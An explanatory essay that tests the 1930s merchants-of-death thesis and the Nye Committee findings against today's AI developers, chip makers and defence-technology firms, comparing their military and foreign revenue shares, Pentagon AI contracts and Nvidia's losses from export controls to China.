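# Why AI developers' incentives may differ from those of classic arms makers

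## The charge against arms makers and how to test it on AI companies

The merchants-of-death thesis, prominent in the 1930s, held that private arms makers stirred up arms races and wars for profit. Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry now make a charge that sounds similar. They say that AI companies talk up a race with China because it is good for business, and that this talk makes conflict between the United States and China more likely. These companies look rather different from Krupp and Vickers, the German and British gun makers that the older critics had in mind. They earn mostly from civilian customers, often want to sell abroad, and may mainly want their own government to leave them alone. Whether the merchants-of-death thesis applies to them depends on exactly what the older critics alleged.

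The charge against arms makers became famous through a 1934 bestseller, *The Merchants of Death*, by Helmuth Engelbrecht, who taught at the University of Chicago, and the journalist Frank Hanighen. Written for American readers already disillusioned with the First World War, the book told the history of the arms trade firm by firm, with that war at the centre. According to the extract in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*, US munitions exports rose from $40 million in 1914 to $1.29 billion in 1916, and munitions shares fell by between 5 and 40 per cent every time there was talk of peace. Du Pont, the American powder maker, earned about $6 million a year before the war and averaged about $58 million a year during it, according to figures that the historian Tooley takes from the book in *Merchants of Death Revisited*. Fortune's *Arms and the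 Men*, a magazine article from the same year, made the accusation most bluntly, saying that the axioms of Europe's arms makers were to prolong war and disturb peace.

The US Senate began investigating the matter that September. A special committee on the munitions industry, led by Senator Gerald P. Nye of North Dakota, held 93 hearings over the next year and a half and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The committee's report (Nye Committee, 1936) quotes the companies' letters at length, which makes it the better guide to what the firms did.

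### What the committee found

Some of it was threat inflation, which means presenting a foreign danger as greater than the evidence supports. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story raising fears of war with Japan. The newspaper that first ran the story had already thoroughly discredited the story's source.

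Bribery was more routine. The Nye Committee found that almost all the American companies it investigated had at times used favours and commissions that amounted to bribing foreign officials or their friends, though it accepted that the heads of some companies apparently did not know. Besides the dishonesty, the senators worried that an official who can expect a commission on the next arms order has less reason to want peace, and that a government buying far more than before will frighten its neighbours into buying too.

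Firms also sold to both sides of a quarrel and used sales to one side to win orders from the other. In China, Boeing's agent sold ten aircraft to the Canton government and reported that the deal was quite a stimulant to sales to the rival government in Nanking. In South America, the Vickers agent had just landed a huge order in Peru when he boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much, and more modern equipment. Vesperoni's *War profiteering* models a dealer who can arm two sides fighting over a resource, where each side's share grows with its weapons. Selling to both is always the dealer's best plan when the two shares add up to the whole resource, so that one buyer's gain is the other's loss. In other cases it may not be.

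The committee found no record of any munitions company helping any proposal to limit arms, but it did find that some had opposed almost all of them, including the 1927 naval conference at Geneva. Company executives were frank in their private letters. When Peru and Chile settled a border dispute, a vice president of Electric Boat, the American firm that supplied Peru's submarines, wrote to his counterpart at Vickers-Armstrong, which supplied Chile. He said it was too bad that the "pernicious activities of our State Department" had slowed Peru's orders.

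None of this proves that the firms caused wars, and the committee did not claim that it did. It wrote that the evidence did not show that munitions makers alone had started any war, and that wars rarely have a single cause. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center reports that the committee found little support for the theory that interested the public most, that the industry had conspired to draw the United States into the First World War. Historians dispute how much the arms makers' conduct contributed to wars. Tooley, who is sympathetic to the book, writes that most historians since 1945 have focused instead on governments that armed because other governments were arming. Engelbrecht and Hanighen also made a more careful claim than their title suggests, that the war system had created the arms industry and not the reverse.

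The senators agreed on the findings but not on the remedy. The Press Association's *Munition Makers* reported in 1936 that four wanted to nationalise the munitions industry and three preferred stricter supervision. Congress did not nationalise the industry, but according to the U.S. Senate, the inquiry inspired three neutrality acts.

### Three links that must all hold

The reviewer for The Spectator (1934) thought that the book contained the material for an argument more than the argument itself. That seems right, and it applies to a good deal of what critics now write about AI companies. A pile of stories about greedy salesmen does not show that the salesmen made war likelier. To get there, three things have to be true at once:

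1. The firm gains from tension between states.
2. The firm can move its government.
3. What the government then does provokes a rival.

If any one of these fails, the firm may still be behaving badly, but it is not driving escalation. Escalation here means a step by one state that raises the risk or intensity of conflict with another, such as economic coercion, military build-up or the use of force.

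A classic arms maker, a firm that earns most of its revenue from weapons sold to governments, almost certainly gains from conflict. A salesman for Federal Laboratories, one of the firms whose letters the Nye Committee read, complained that in his business "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living."

Influence over government is harder to establish, even with the letters as evidence. In 1932–33, the Senate adopted, without opposition, an arms embargo that President Hoover supported. The munitions companies worked against it, Senator Bingham then had it reconsidered and killed, and the companies and their association thanked him. But the War Department also opposed the embargo, because it wanted arms exports to keep the manufacturers in business for the next war, and it might have prevailed without the companies' lobbying. The same difficulty will arise with AI, because officials in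 Washington have their own reasons to worry about China and may not need a company to give them any.

The committee's best evidence of provocation comes from South America. Just after the First World War, Chile bought a considerable battle fleet from Vickers. The purchase caused agitation in Brazil, Argentina and Peru, and Vickers and Electric Boat split the resulting business. Electric Boat's president wrote that the arms Peru wanted would not guarantee victory, since the other side was much stronger, and were more likely to bring the conflict to a head. His company still sold Peru the arms. Governments could also block such sales. One US administration withdrew the Navy's offer to sell destroyers to Peru because the sale might encourage a war with Chile.

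The last link, that the rival feels threatened, needs more argument with AI than it did with battleships. A fleet threatens anyone within its range, but a rival has a much less obvious reason to feel threatened when talk of a race persuades a government to drop a safety rule. Much depends on what else the government does for the same reason.

### Four kinds of firm

The term "AI companies" covers businesses with quite different customers, and critics do not always distinguish between them, though some try. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece written before the 2024 US election, accused the technology industry of using competition with China to shield itself from regulation. It said this lobbying extended beyond defence-focused companies such as Palantir to the biggest public companies, above all Meta. A company that sells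 targeting software to an army and one that sells a chatbot to office workers can both use race rhetoric, meaning public claims that a country must beat a rival to advanced AI, but for different reasons.

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek train general-purpose models. Chip makers such as Nvidia design or manufacture the processors that run those models. They are directly exposed to export controls, the rules that ban or require a licence for sales of specified goods, software or technology to foreign buyers. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power to anyone who needs it, including AI developers. Defence-technology firms such as Anduril sell AI-based products largely to armed forces and security agencies. One company can belong to several categories (Google trains models, designs chips and runs a cloud business), so it helps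 to think of them as lines of business.

Defence-technology firms are the most similar to classic arms makers, but the resemblance is only partial. In *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, Afina (2023) notes that Palantir had a three-year, £75 million deal with the UK's Ministry of Defence, as well as contracts with the National Health Service in England and a partnership with Ferrari's racing team. She sees this as a sign that military and civilian business are becoming harder to separate, and points to the growth of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. She adds that states remain the main clients for military AI.

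A small military revenue share (the part of a firm's revenue that comes from armed forces, directly or through contractors) lowers one incentive but does not determine what a firm will do, so AI developers can't be cleared of the charge just because weapons are a sideline for them. In the 1930s, the Nye Committee found that almost none of the American munitions companies made only military goods. Colt and the aircraft companies sold most of their output to the services, but many of the largest suppliers to the Army and Navy were mainly civilian manufacturers, such as General Electric, Westinghouse, General Motors and du Pont. Yet du Pont appears throughout the committee's report, objecting to publicity for arms sales before the Geneva arms-traffic conference of 1925 and lining up War and Navy Department opposition to a 1932 resolution against arms exports.

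### Adding up what a firm gains from tension

A simple sum helps to keep the incentives apart. It is this reference's own illustration and not a published model:

*gain from tension = change in military sales + change in foreign sales + savings from lighter regulation + change in government favours*

Foreign sales here means civilian sales abroad, because military sales already cover arms exports. Government favours include subsidies, permits and protection from competitors. Any of the four terms can be negative.

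In an invented example, a classic arms maker has total sales of 100, of which 90 are military. Tension rises, and its military sales grow by 20 per cent. If nothing else changes, its total sales rise by 18.

An AI developer also has sales of 100, but only 2 are military and 50 come from civilian customers abroad. The same 20 per cent rise in military sales adds 0.4. Suppose that tension also costs it 10 per cent of its foreign sales, or 5, because some foreign governments shut it out or some customers switch to a local supplier. Its total sales therefore fall by 4.6. With government favours unchanged, it comes out ahead only if lighter regulation is worth more than 4.6 to it.

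The result is much more sensitive to foreign sales than to military sales. For defence work alone to make up for the lost foreign sales, the developer's military sales would have to rise by 250 per cent, from 2 to 7. A fall of 0.8 per cent in foreign sales is enough to cancel the military gain.

The calculation makes the developer's incentives look better than they are, because it counts lost sales as lost profit. A firm that loses 5 in sales also avoids the cost of serving those customers, while everything it saves on regulation is profit. If the developer keeps half of each unit of sales as profit, the regulatory relief it needs falls from 4.6 to 2.3. The calculation also measures only incentives, and people who run AI companies may sincerely believe that their country must stay ahead of China. Responsible Statecraft allows for this too, describing the desire for profit and the desire to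 support US military power as often intertwined.

"Tension" can mean talk of rivalry or an actual rupture, in which markets close and governments retaliate, and I think the sum shows this distinction more clearly than the 1930s debate did. The classic arms maker gains from both, and more from the rupture. For the AI developer, the two can have opposite effects. Suppose race rhetoric wins it regulatory relief worth 3 and no foreign customer leaves, so it gains 3. If relations then break down, it keeps the relief, gains its 0.4 in military sales and loses 5 abroad, which leaves it 1.6 worse off than if nobody had mentioned a race. A firm like that would want the talk to continue without a rupture.

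The Nye Committee's report offers a rough precedent. Before the Washington disarmament conference of 1922, American chemical companies had acquired the German industry's patents cheaply. As the conference approached, extensive propaganda promoted high tariffs on grounds of national defence. News stories from London and Paris gave Americans the impression that Britain and France were building great poison-gas factories, and a du Pont agent wrote some of them under an assumed name. The companies did not need a war with Britain or France to get tariff protection. But the conference met in that atmosphere, and on poison gas it only repeated older declarations that the armies of the First World War had already violated. The committee conceded that its record of the companies' part in this was incomplete, so it is unclear how much the scare stories contributed to that result.

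## How much of the revenue is military

In the invented example above, the arms maker drew 90 per cent of its sales from the military and the AI developer 2 per cent. The biggest arms makers do draw about 90 per cent of their sales from the military. For AI developers, 2 per cent is probably too high, although that estimate can only be based on publicly known contracts.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ranks the world's 100 largest arms companies every year. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that arms made up 91 per cent of 2024 revenue at Lockheed Martin, 92 per cent at Northrop Grumman and 95 per cent at Britain's BAE Systems. The share was much lower at RTX, second in the ranking, at 54 per cent, and at Boeing, at 46 per cent, because both also supply civil aviation.

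SIPRI counts only goods and services designed specifically for military purposes, not general-purpose goods such as fuel and office equipment. An ordinary chatbot licence that the Pentagon buys for its clerks might therefore not count as arms revenue. The estimates for AI developers below include any money from armed forces, so the gap between the two industries would be a little wider if both were measured the same way.

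### How a classic arms maker earns its money

Arms makers depend on the military because their facilities are built to make weapons, which few other customers can buy. A shipyard that builds nuclear-powered submarines, for example, has no civilian customers. Its main buyer is its own government, which usually also decides which foreign governments may buy from it.

Governments also depend on arms makers, because they can't easily switch suppliers once they have chosen a design. Northrop Grumman is the main contractor for Sentinel, a programme to replace America's land-based nuclear missiles. The programme's estimated cost rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2024, which breached legal limits that would end most programmes. Scarazzato and colleagues report that the Department of Defense kept it going on the grounds that there was no alternative.

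These programmes also last for decades. The latest estimate for developing and buying Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter is $485 billion, which is $89.5 billion more than the 2012 baseline. Keeping the aircraft flying will cost almost $1.6 trillion more, and Lockheed is the main contractor for that too, so most of the money comes after the aircraft have left the factory. A firm with a contract like this needs its government to keep believing in the threat for decades, even if there is never a war.

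Many arms contracts are cost-based, meaning the government repays what the firm spends and adds a profit. China long paid suppliers of major weapons their costs plus 5 per cent, according to *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita about research by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. A supplier earned 5 on a weapon that cost 100 to make and 7.5 if the cost rose to 150, so it had no reason to economise. Beijing changed its pricing rules in 2019 and began to hold more competitive tenders, and some suppliers now earn less for the same number of systems.

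Other contracts put the risk on the firm. Boeing agreed to fixed prices for its KC-46A tanker and T-7A trainer aircraft, and lost $3.8 billion on the two programmes in 2024.

Recent figures support the old suspicion that arms makers do well when states feel threatened. In 2024, 77 of the top 100 companies increased their arms revenues, and Scarazzato and colleagues link the rise in demand mainly to geopolitical tension. Rheinmetall, the German maker of ammunition and armoured vehicles, grew by 47 per cent. Czechoslovak Group almost tripled its arms revenues, and about half of its revenue was connected to Ukraine. Iran's missile attacks on Israel raised demand for the Israeli firm Rafael's missile defences to unprecedented levels.

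At least 38 of the top 100 also expanded their production capacity that year. A company that builds a shell factory still needs orders for it after the war that justified it ends, and the factory can't switch to making household goods. This is probably the strongest reason to expect an arms maker to resist peace, and it becomes stronger as more factories are built in crises.

Arms makers earn money from tension only when a government signs a contract. The combined arms revenues of the eight Chinese companies in the ranking fell by 10 per cent in 2024, while most of the world's arms makers were growing. Corruption allegations had led the Chinese authorities to postpone or review major orders, and the arms revenues of NORINCO, which makes tanks and artillery, fell by 31 per cent.

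### Selling one model to everyone

An AI developer sells access to the same model to anyone who will pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it submitted its stock-market prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. No customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the top five together made up about a quarter.

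Most of these customers pay by usage. This revenue is less secure than revenue from a fighter programme, because a customer who finds a better model can use Claude less. Usage-based payment also means that no single buyer, including the Pentagon, can sustain or ruin the company.

AI developers have a version of the arms maker's factory problem. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it needs revenue to pay for it. But if it loses a military customer, it can use the same computers to serve a law firm the next day. The company is therefore under pressure to find customers of any kind, and far more of them are civilian than military.

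The contrast weakens when the military wants its own version of a product. That version needs its own engineers, who depend on its only buyer much as an arms maker does. The Pentagon's recent agreements move somewhat in this direction.

### What the Pentagon has agreed to buy

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks of several steps instead of only answering questions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The department did not name the missions. The $200 million is the most the government may spend under each contract, and the amount it has committed to pay is often far less.

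More detail emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. The department now runs tools based on these prototypes on its classified networks.

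Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told Biddle that this seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together. She was most struck by the terms on which the companies' engineers help build systems for surveillance and targeting. Revenue share is therefore a poor measure of the relationship, which may be closer than the sums suggest.

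One of the documents describes a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom refuse a military request. OpenAI said that it had rejected this wording in a draft and that the signed contract does not contain it (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whatever the final contract contains, the Pentagon seems to have wanted something that OpenAI's civilian customers can't buy.

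In May 2026, the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements to use AI on classified networks. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* lists eight companies: Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists all of these except Oracle. Anthropic was not included because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

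It is unclear how much new business the agreements represent, because the department did not disclose what it was paying and some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced in March. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, whereas Nvidia and Reflection were new to such work. Nvidia's agreement covered its Nemotron AI models, not the chips that make most of its money.

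The agreements show that a supplier's position in this market can be weak. After the quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed up several other companies within months. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said it would have been irresponsible to rely on one company. The Pentagon could not turn to other suppliers in this way when the cost of Sentinel rose by 81 per cent. An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon has rivals with similar products, so it can't count on decades of income from a single sale.

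### Who receives the federal money

The broadest count of US government spending on AI comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched for federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI and found 1,743 for the period from September 2023 to March 2026. The government had committed to pay $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could be worth up to $91.8 billion. The Department of Defense accounted for 98.9 per cent of the potential value.

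The $7.2 billion commitment covers about two and a half years, so it comes to just under $3 billion a year. Treating the $91.8 billion as spending would overstate that commitment by a factor of almost thirteen.

The growth figures need more care because the published baselines conflict. The Brookings report of May 2026 gives obligations of $675 million for its 2024 edition. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published a month later, gives $355 million. Both report a rise of 966 per cent to $7.2 billion, which is consistent only with the $675 million baseline. In the May report, $355 million is the potential value of contracts in the 2022 edition, so the later article probably copied the wrong number.

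The May report also says that the Defense Department's potential contracts grew by 1,605 per cent, from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, but that is a rise of about 2,000 per cent. One article counts 489 contracts in the 2024 edition and the other counts 961, apparently because the second adds the 472 contracts from 2022. The three editions cover periods of different lengths, from 20 months to more than five years. Spending has clearly grown very fast, but none of these percentages is a reliable growth rate.

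Most of the money seems to go to companies other than AI developers. In the 2022 edition, small firms, many of them near military bases, dominated the market. By 2024, larger contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services had entered it, and Denford and colleagues say that large, established vendors now dominate. The four agreements of July 2025 could be worth $800 million in total, less than 1 per cent of the $91.8 billion. The May 2026 agreements came after the count ended and could change this, but their value is not public.

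Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, earned 65 per cent of its revenue from military work in 2024, according to Scarazzato and colleagues. If it is typical of the large vendors, much of the military's AI budget goes to firms that depended on military budgets before they sold any AI. Critics looking for a modern "merchant of death" may find a closer match in these contractors than in the companies that train the models.

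### The shares side by side

The July 2025 agreements give a starting point for estimating the AI developers' military revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, of which $1.16 billion came in the first half, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue over the twelve months to June 2026 was therefore $19.72 billion. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in those twelve months, it would have provided 1 per cent of that revenue. The Pentagon almost certainly paid less, because it fell out with Anthropic partway through the period.

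OpenAI's agreement runs for two years, so its ceiling averages $100 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which is now more than $10 billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. If Google's agreement also runs for two years, its ceiling is worth about 0.03 per cent of Alphabet's revenue each year.

Microsoft and Nvidia were not part of the July agreements and don't report a military share of revenue. Even if one company had received every dollar in the Brookings count, about $2.9 billion a year, that would be only 1.2 per cent of Microsoft's $245 billion revenue in its 2024 financial year, or 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's $130.5 billion revenue in the year to January 2025.

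This bound covers only contracts that mention AI. It excludes the ordinary software and cloud services that Microsoft sells to armed forces and the chips that contractors buy from Nvidia, so the true shares could be higher. Still, 5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue would be about $12 billion a year, more than the arms revenue of Thales, the world's 15th-largest arms company.

Defence-technology firms fall between AI developers and arms makers, or close to the arms makers. Palantir reported revenue of $2.87 billion in 2024, of which governments paid $1.57 billion, or 55 per cent. The government figure includes payments from civilian bodies such as health services, so the military share is lower. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, is private and publishes no accounts, but most of its revenue is probably military.

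| Company | Kind of firm | Military share of revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Classic arms maker | 95% | Scarazzato and colleagues, 2024 |
| Northrop Grumman | Classic arms maker | 92% | Scarazzato and colleagues, 2024 |
| Lockheed Martin | Classic arms maker | 91% | Scarazzato and colleagues, 2024 |
| Anduril | Defence-technology firm | Probably most of it | No public accounts |
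| Palantir | Defence-technology firm | Below about 55% | All government revenue, 2024 |
| Nvidia | Chip maker | Up to about 2% from AI contracts | All federal AI obligations, as if paid to Nvidia |
| Microsoft | Cloud provider | Up to about 1% from AI contracts | All federal AI obligations, as if paid to Microsoft |
| Anthropic | AI developer | Up to about 1% from the known agreement | Full $200 million within one year |
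| OpenAI | AI developer | Below 1% from the known agreement | $100 million a year |
| Google | AI developer | About 0.03% from the known agreement | $100 million a year |

xAI does not fit the pattern, because it now belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites. Scarazzato and colleagues estimate SpaceX's arms revenues at $1.81 billion in 2024, about twice the previous year's figure, though they call the estimate highly uncertain. xAI may earn little from the military itself, but its owner has a substantial military business to protect.

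### Why a low share may not settle the matter

Military work is also a small part of Anthropic's growth so far. A critic could prefer this measure to today's share of revenue, because companies care about where their growth will come from. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $15.1 billion higher than a year earlier, and the whole $200 million would account for 1.3 per cent of that increase. Military spending on AI has grown very fast, but so has the civilian market.

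Even large Pentagon contracts would provide only a small share of Anthropic's revenue. If the company settled its dispute with the department and won a tenth of the $91.8 billion, spread over five years, it would receive about $1.8 billion a year. According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at the same pace. The military would therefore provide less than 3 per cent.

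The argument about growth would become much stronger if civilian demand stalled. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and could not find enough private customers would have good reason to seek defence contracts. That has not happened yet. Revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which thezvi describes as a slowdown.

More seriously, the low estimates may miss military sales made through other companies. Before the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, its models reached classified networks largely through Maven, a military platform run by Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The military's payment would have gone to Palantir first. Sales through cloud providers can also hide the final customer. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*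 reports that 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and 48 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 went through Amazon and Google.

The 1 per cent figure for Anthropic is therefore a limit on one agreement, not on all use of Claude by soldiers and intelligence analysts. A rough comparison shows how much revenue the figure could leave out. For the military to have provided 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, it would have had to spend about $1.6 billion on Claude in six months. All the federal AI contracts in the Brookings count averaged about $1.4 billion per six months, spread across hundreds of contracts with many firms.

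The true figure could be higher. Spending was rising, so the latest six months were probably above the average, and the count could miss secret contracts and any whose description does not mention AI. It also excludes sales to foreign armed forces. Even if the uncounted sales were several times the known ones, the military share of Anthropic's revenue would still be far below Lockheed Martin's.

A company can also lobby for military spending even if it earns little from the military. The manager of a government-sales unit may depend entirely on defence contracts that the chief executive would hardly notice losing, and a campaign in Washington costs very little compared with a contract worth $200 million. As with du Pont in the 1930s, a low military share of revenue indicates how much the company as a whole stands to gain, but not what one part of it will ask for.

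The rest of the company could hold that unit back if talk of conflict frightens away other customers. A specialist firm has fewer people with a reason to object. Scale AI and Palantir are useful cases because both have warned about China while winning large defence contracts.

Scale AI, which prepares the data that AI developers use to train and test their models, signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2022 worth up to about $250 million. In January 2025, its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Later that year, the Pentagon signed another agreement with Scale, worth up to $100 million. Wang's warning may have helped Scale win the later agreement, but the earlier one may have encouraged the warning just as much, and Wang may simply have believed what he said.

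Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2025 that either America or China would win in AI. That August, the US Army announced an agreement that allows it to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts, so much of this was not new business. Palantir had sued the Army in 2016 for refusing to consider commercial products like its own, and won. Officials may have chosen Palantir in 2025 for its software, its long record with the Army or the cost of switching, and might have done so even if Karp had never mentioned China.

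Contract papers like the ones The Intercept obtained record what a company agreed to build and the most it could be paid, but not what its executives told officials beforehand or whether anyone believed them. The Nye Committee could go further because it had the companies' private letters.

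## Foreign customers and the cost of a divided market

AI developers earn so little from armed forces that foreign sales matter far more to them in the calculation set out earlier. Those sales give a developer a reason to want calm between states only if it sells to the state its own government is in dispute with. A developer with customers in Japan and Brazil but none in China may lose nothing when relations between Washington and Beijing worsen, and could even gain.

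### Why AI companies want the whole world

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Serving each extra customer costs money because every answer takes computing time, but it costs far less than training a separate model. Similarly, Nvidia pays its engineers once to design a processor and then pays manufacturers for each copy.

In an invented example, a model costs 1,000 to train, and each customer pays 10 a year and costs 4 to serve. In one year, 120 customers at home bring in 720 after serving costs, so the developer loses 280 on the model. Another 100 customers abroad would turn that loss into a profit of 320. The model is therefore worth training only if the developer can also sell abroad, even though most of its customers are at home.

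Nvidia's accounts show how profitable an extra sale can be. In the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia (2026), the cost of its products took 25 per cent of revenue, and research and development another 7.4 per cent. A further dollar of sales would therefore leave roughly 75 cents after product costs, provided Nvidia could make the chips. But the company told investors that it faced supply constraints. A firm that has sold out loses much less when one country stops buying, because another customer will buy the chips.

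Foreign customers also help a product become a standard. Programmers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, because so many people own those chips, and people buy the chips because so much software runs on them. Nvidia calls one of its software packages "essentially an operating system for enterprise AI applications". When a customer switches to a rival's chips, its programmers start writing software for those chips, and Nvidia loses some of this advantage to the rival. Nvidia therefore has reason to want Chinese programmers using its chips even when it earns little from the sales.

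### How much of the revenue is foreign

Customers headquartered outside the United States provided 38 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Three months earlier, Nvidia (2026) had put the share at 22 per cent. The change is a poor guide to where the chips end up, because Nvidia counts revenue by its direct customers' headquarters. Taiwanese companies accounted for three-quarters of the foreign revenue in the July quarter, and many of them build servers for other companies, often American cloud providers.

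The annual figures are steadier. The table uses Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), and the percentages follow from its dollar amounts.

| Year ending | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | China's share | Share from all foreign customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | 48% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | 41% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | 31% |

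Other accounts give about $17 billion for China in the year to January 2025. Both numbers come from Nvidia, which changed its method during the following year, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains.

AI developers' usage figures are easier to find than their revenue figures. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. The foreign share of its revenue is probably much lower, because the usage figure includes free users and excludes the businesses that provide most of its income. Still, Anthropic would lose most of Claude's consumer use if it retreated to its home market.

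### Allies, neutral states and the rival

How much a firm loses from tension with China depends on which foreigners it sells to.

Among America's allies, fear of China can help American sellers. In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restricted government use of the chatbot made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which left other developers with one fewer competitor there. The earlier invented example assumed that tension would cost an AI developer 10 per cent of its foreign sales of 50. If none of those sales were in China and alarm about China raised them by 10 per cent, the developer would gain 5 instead of losing 5. That is optimistic, since allies in a dispute with Washington may want their own suppliers, though such disputes are a different kind of tension from alarm about China.

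In neutral states, Washington may promote American AI to keep Chinese suppliers out, or it may restrict sales for fear that the chips will reach China. In November 2026 it restricted sales. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that a new Commerce Department rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers unusually likely to let chips through to China. The rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. This gives an American cloud provider building in Malaysia an advantage over a Malaysian one.

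Only sales to China give an American firm a direct stake in good relations with Beijing, and this is the kind of trade people mean when they argue that commerce prevents wars. But a firm can sell to China without shipping anything there. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion among researchers, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

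This trade has become large. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A sale that doesn't appear tied to China in Nvidia's accounts may therefore depend on a Chinese customer who rents the chips remotely.

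The November rule targets such tenants. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Earlier that month, Nvidia had told data-centre operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

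Estimates of what the rule will cost Nvidia differ widely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecasts a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, or 10 to 14 per cent of what Nvidia would earn at its latest quarterly pace. Nvidia expects no effect on total revenue, because it has a backlog of other buyers. Both could be right if Jefferies is counting the customers who leave and Nvidia is counting the ones who replace them. The backlog makes Nvidia less dependent on China for now, but losing those customers would hurt it much more if the chip shortage ended.

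### What happened to Nvidia's China business

Before the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, China was one of Nvidia's largest markets, providing about 26 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2022 on the older method of counting. Nvidia responded to the controls by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and sales kept growing. By early 2025, the main one was the H20, a cut-down Hopper data-centre processor.

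On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Because demand for the chip had fallen, it also took a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, for excess stock and supplies it had promised to buy. Sales of a product made for one market depend on political relations with that market, much as an arms maker's shell factory depends on political conditions, although the factory loses its customers when relations improve.

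The government reversed course that summer and decided to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers, taking 15 per cent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia thought it might ship between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical issues were resolved, though the government had still not published a rule for the 15 per cent. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia said that some Chinese customers had licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. By its next annual report, Nvidia had earned only about $60 million from these licences.

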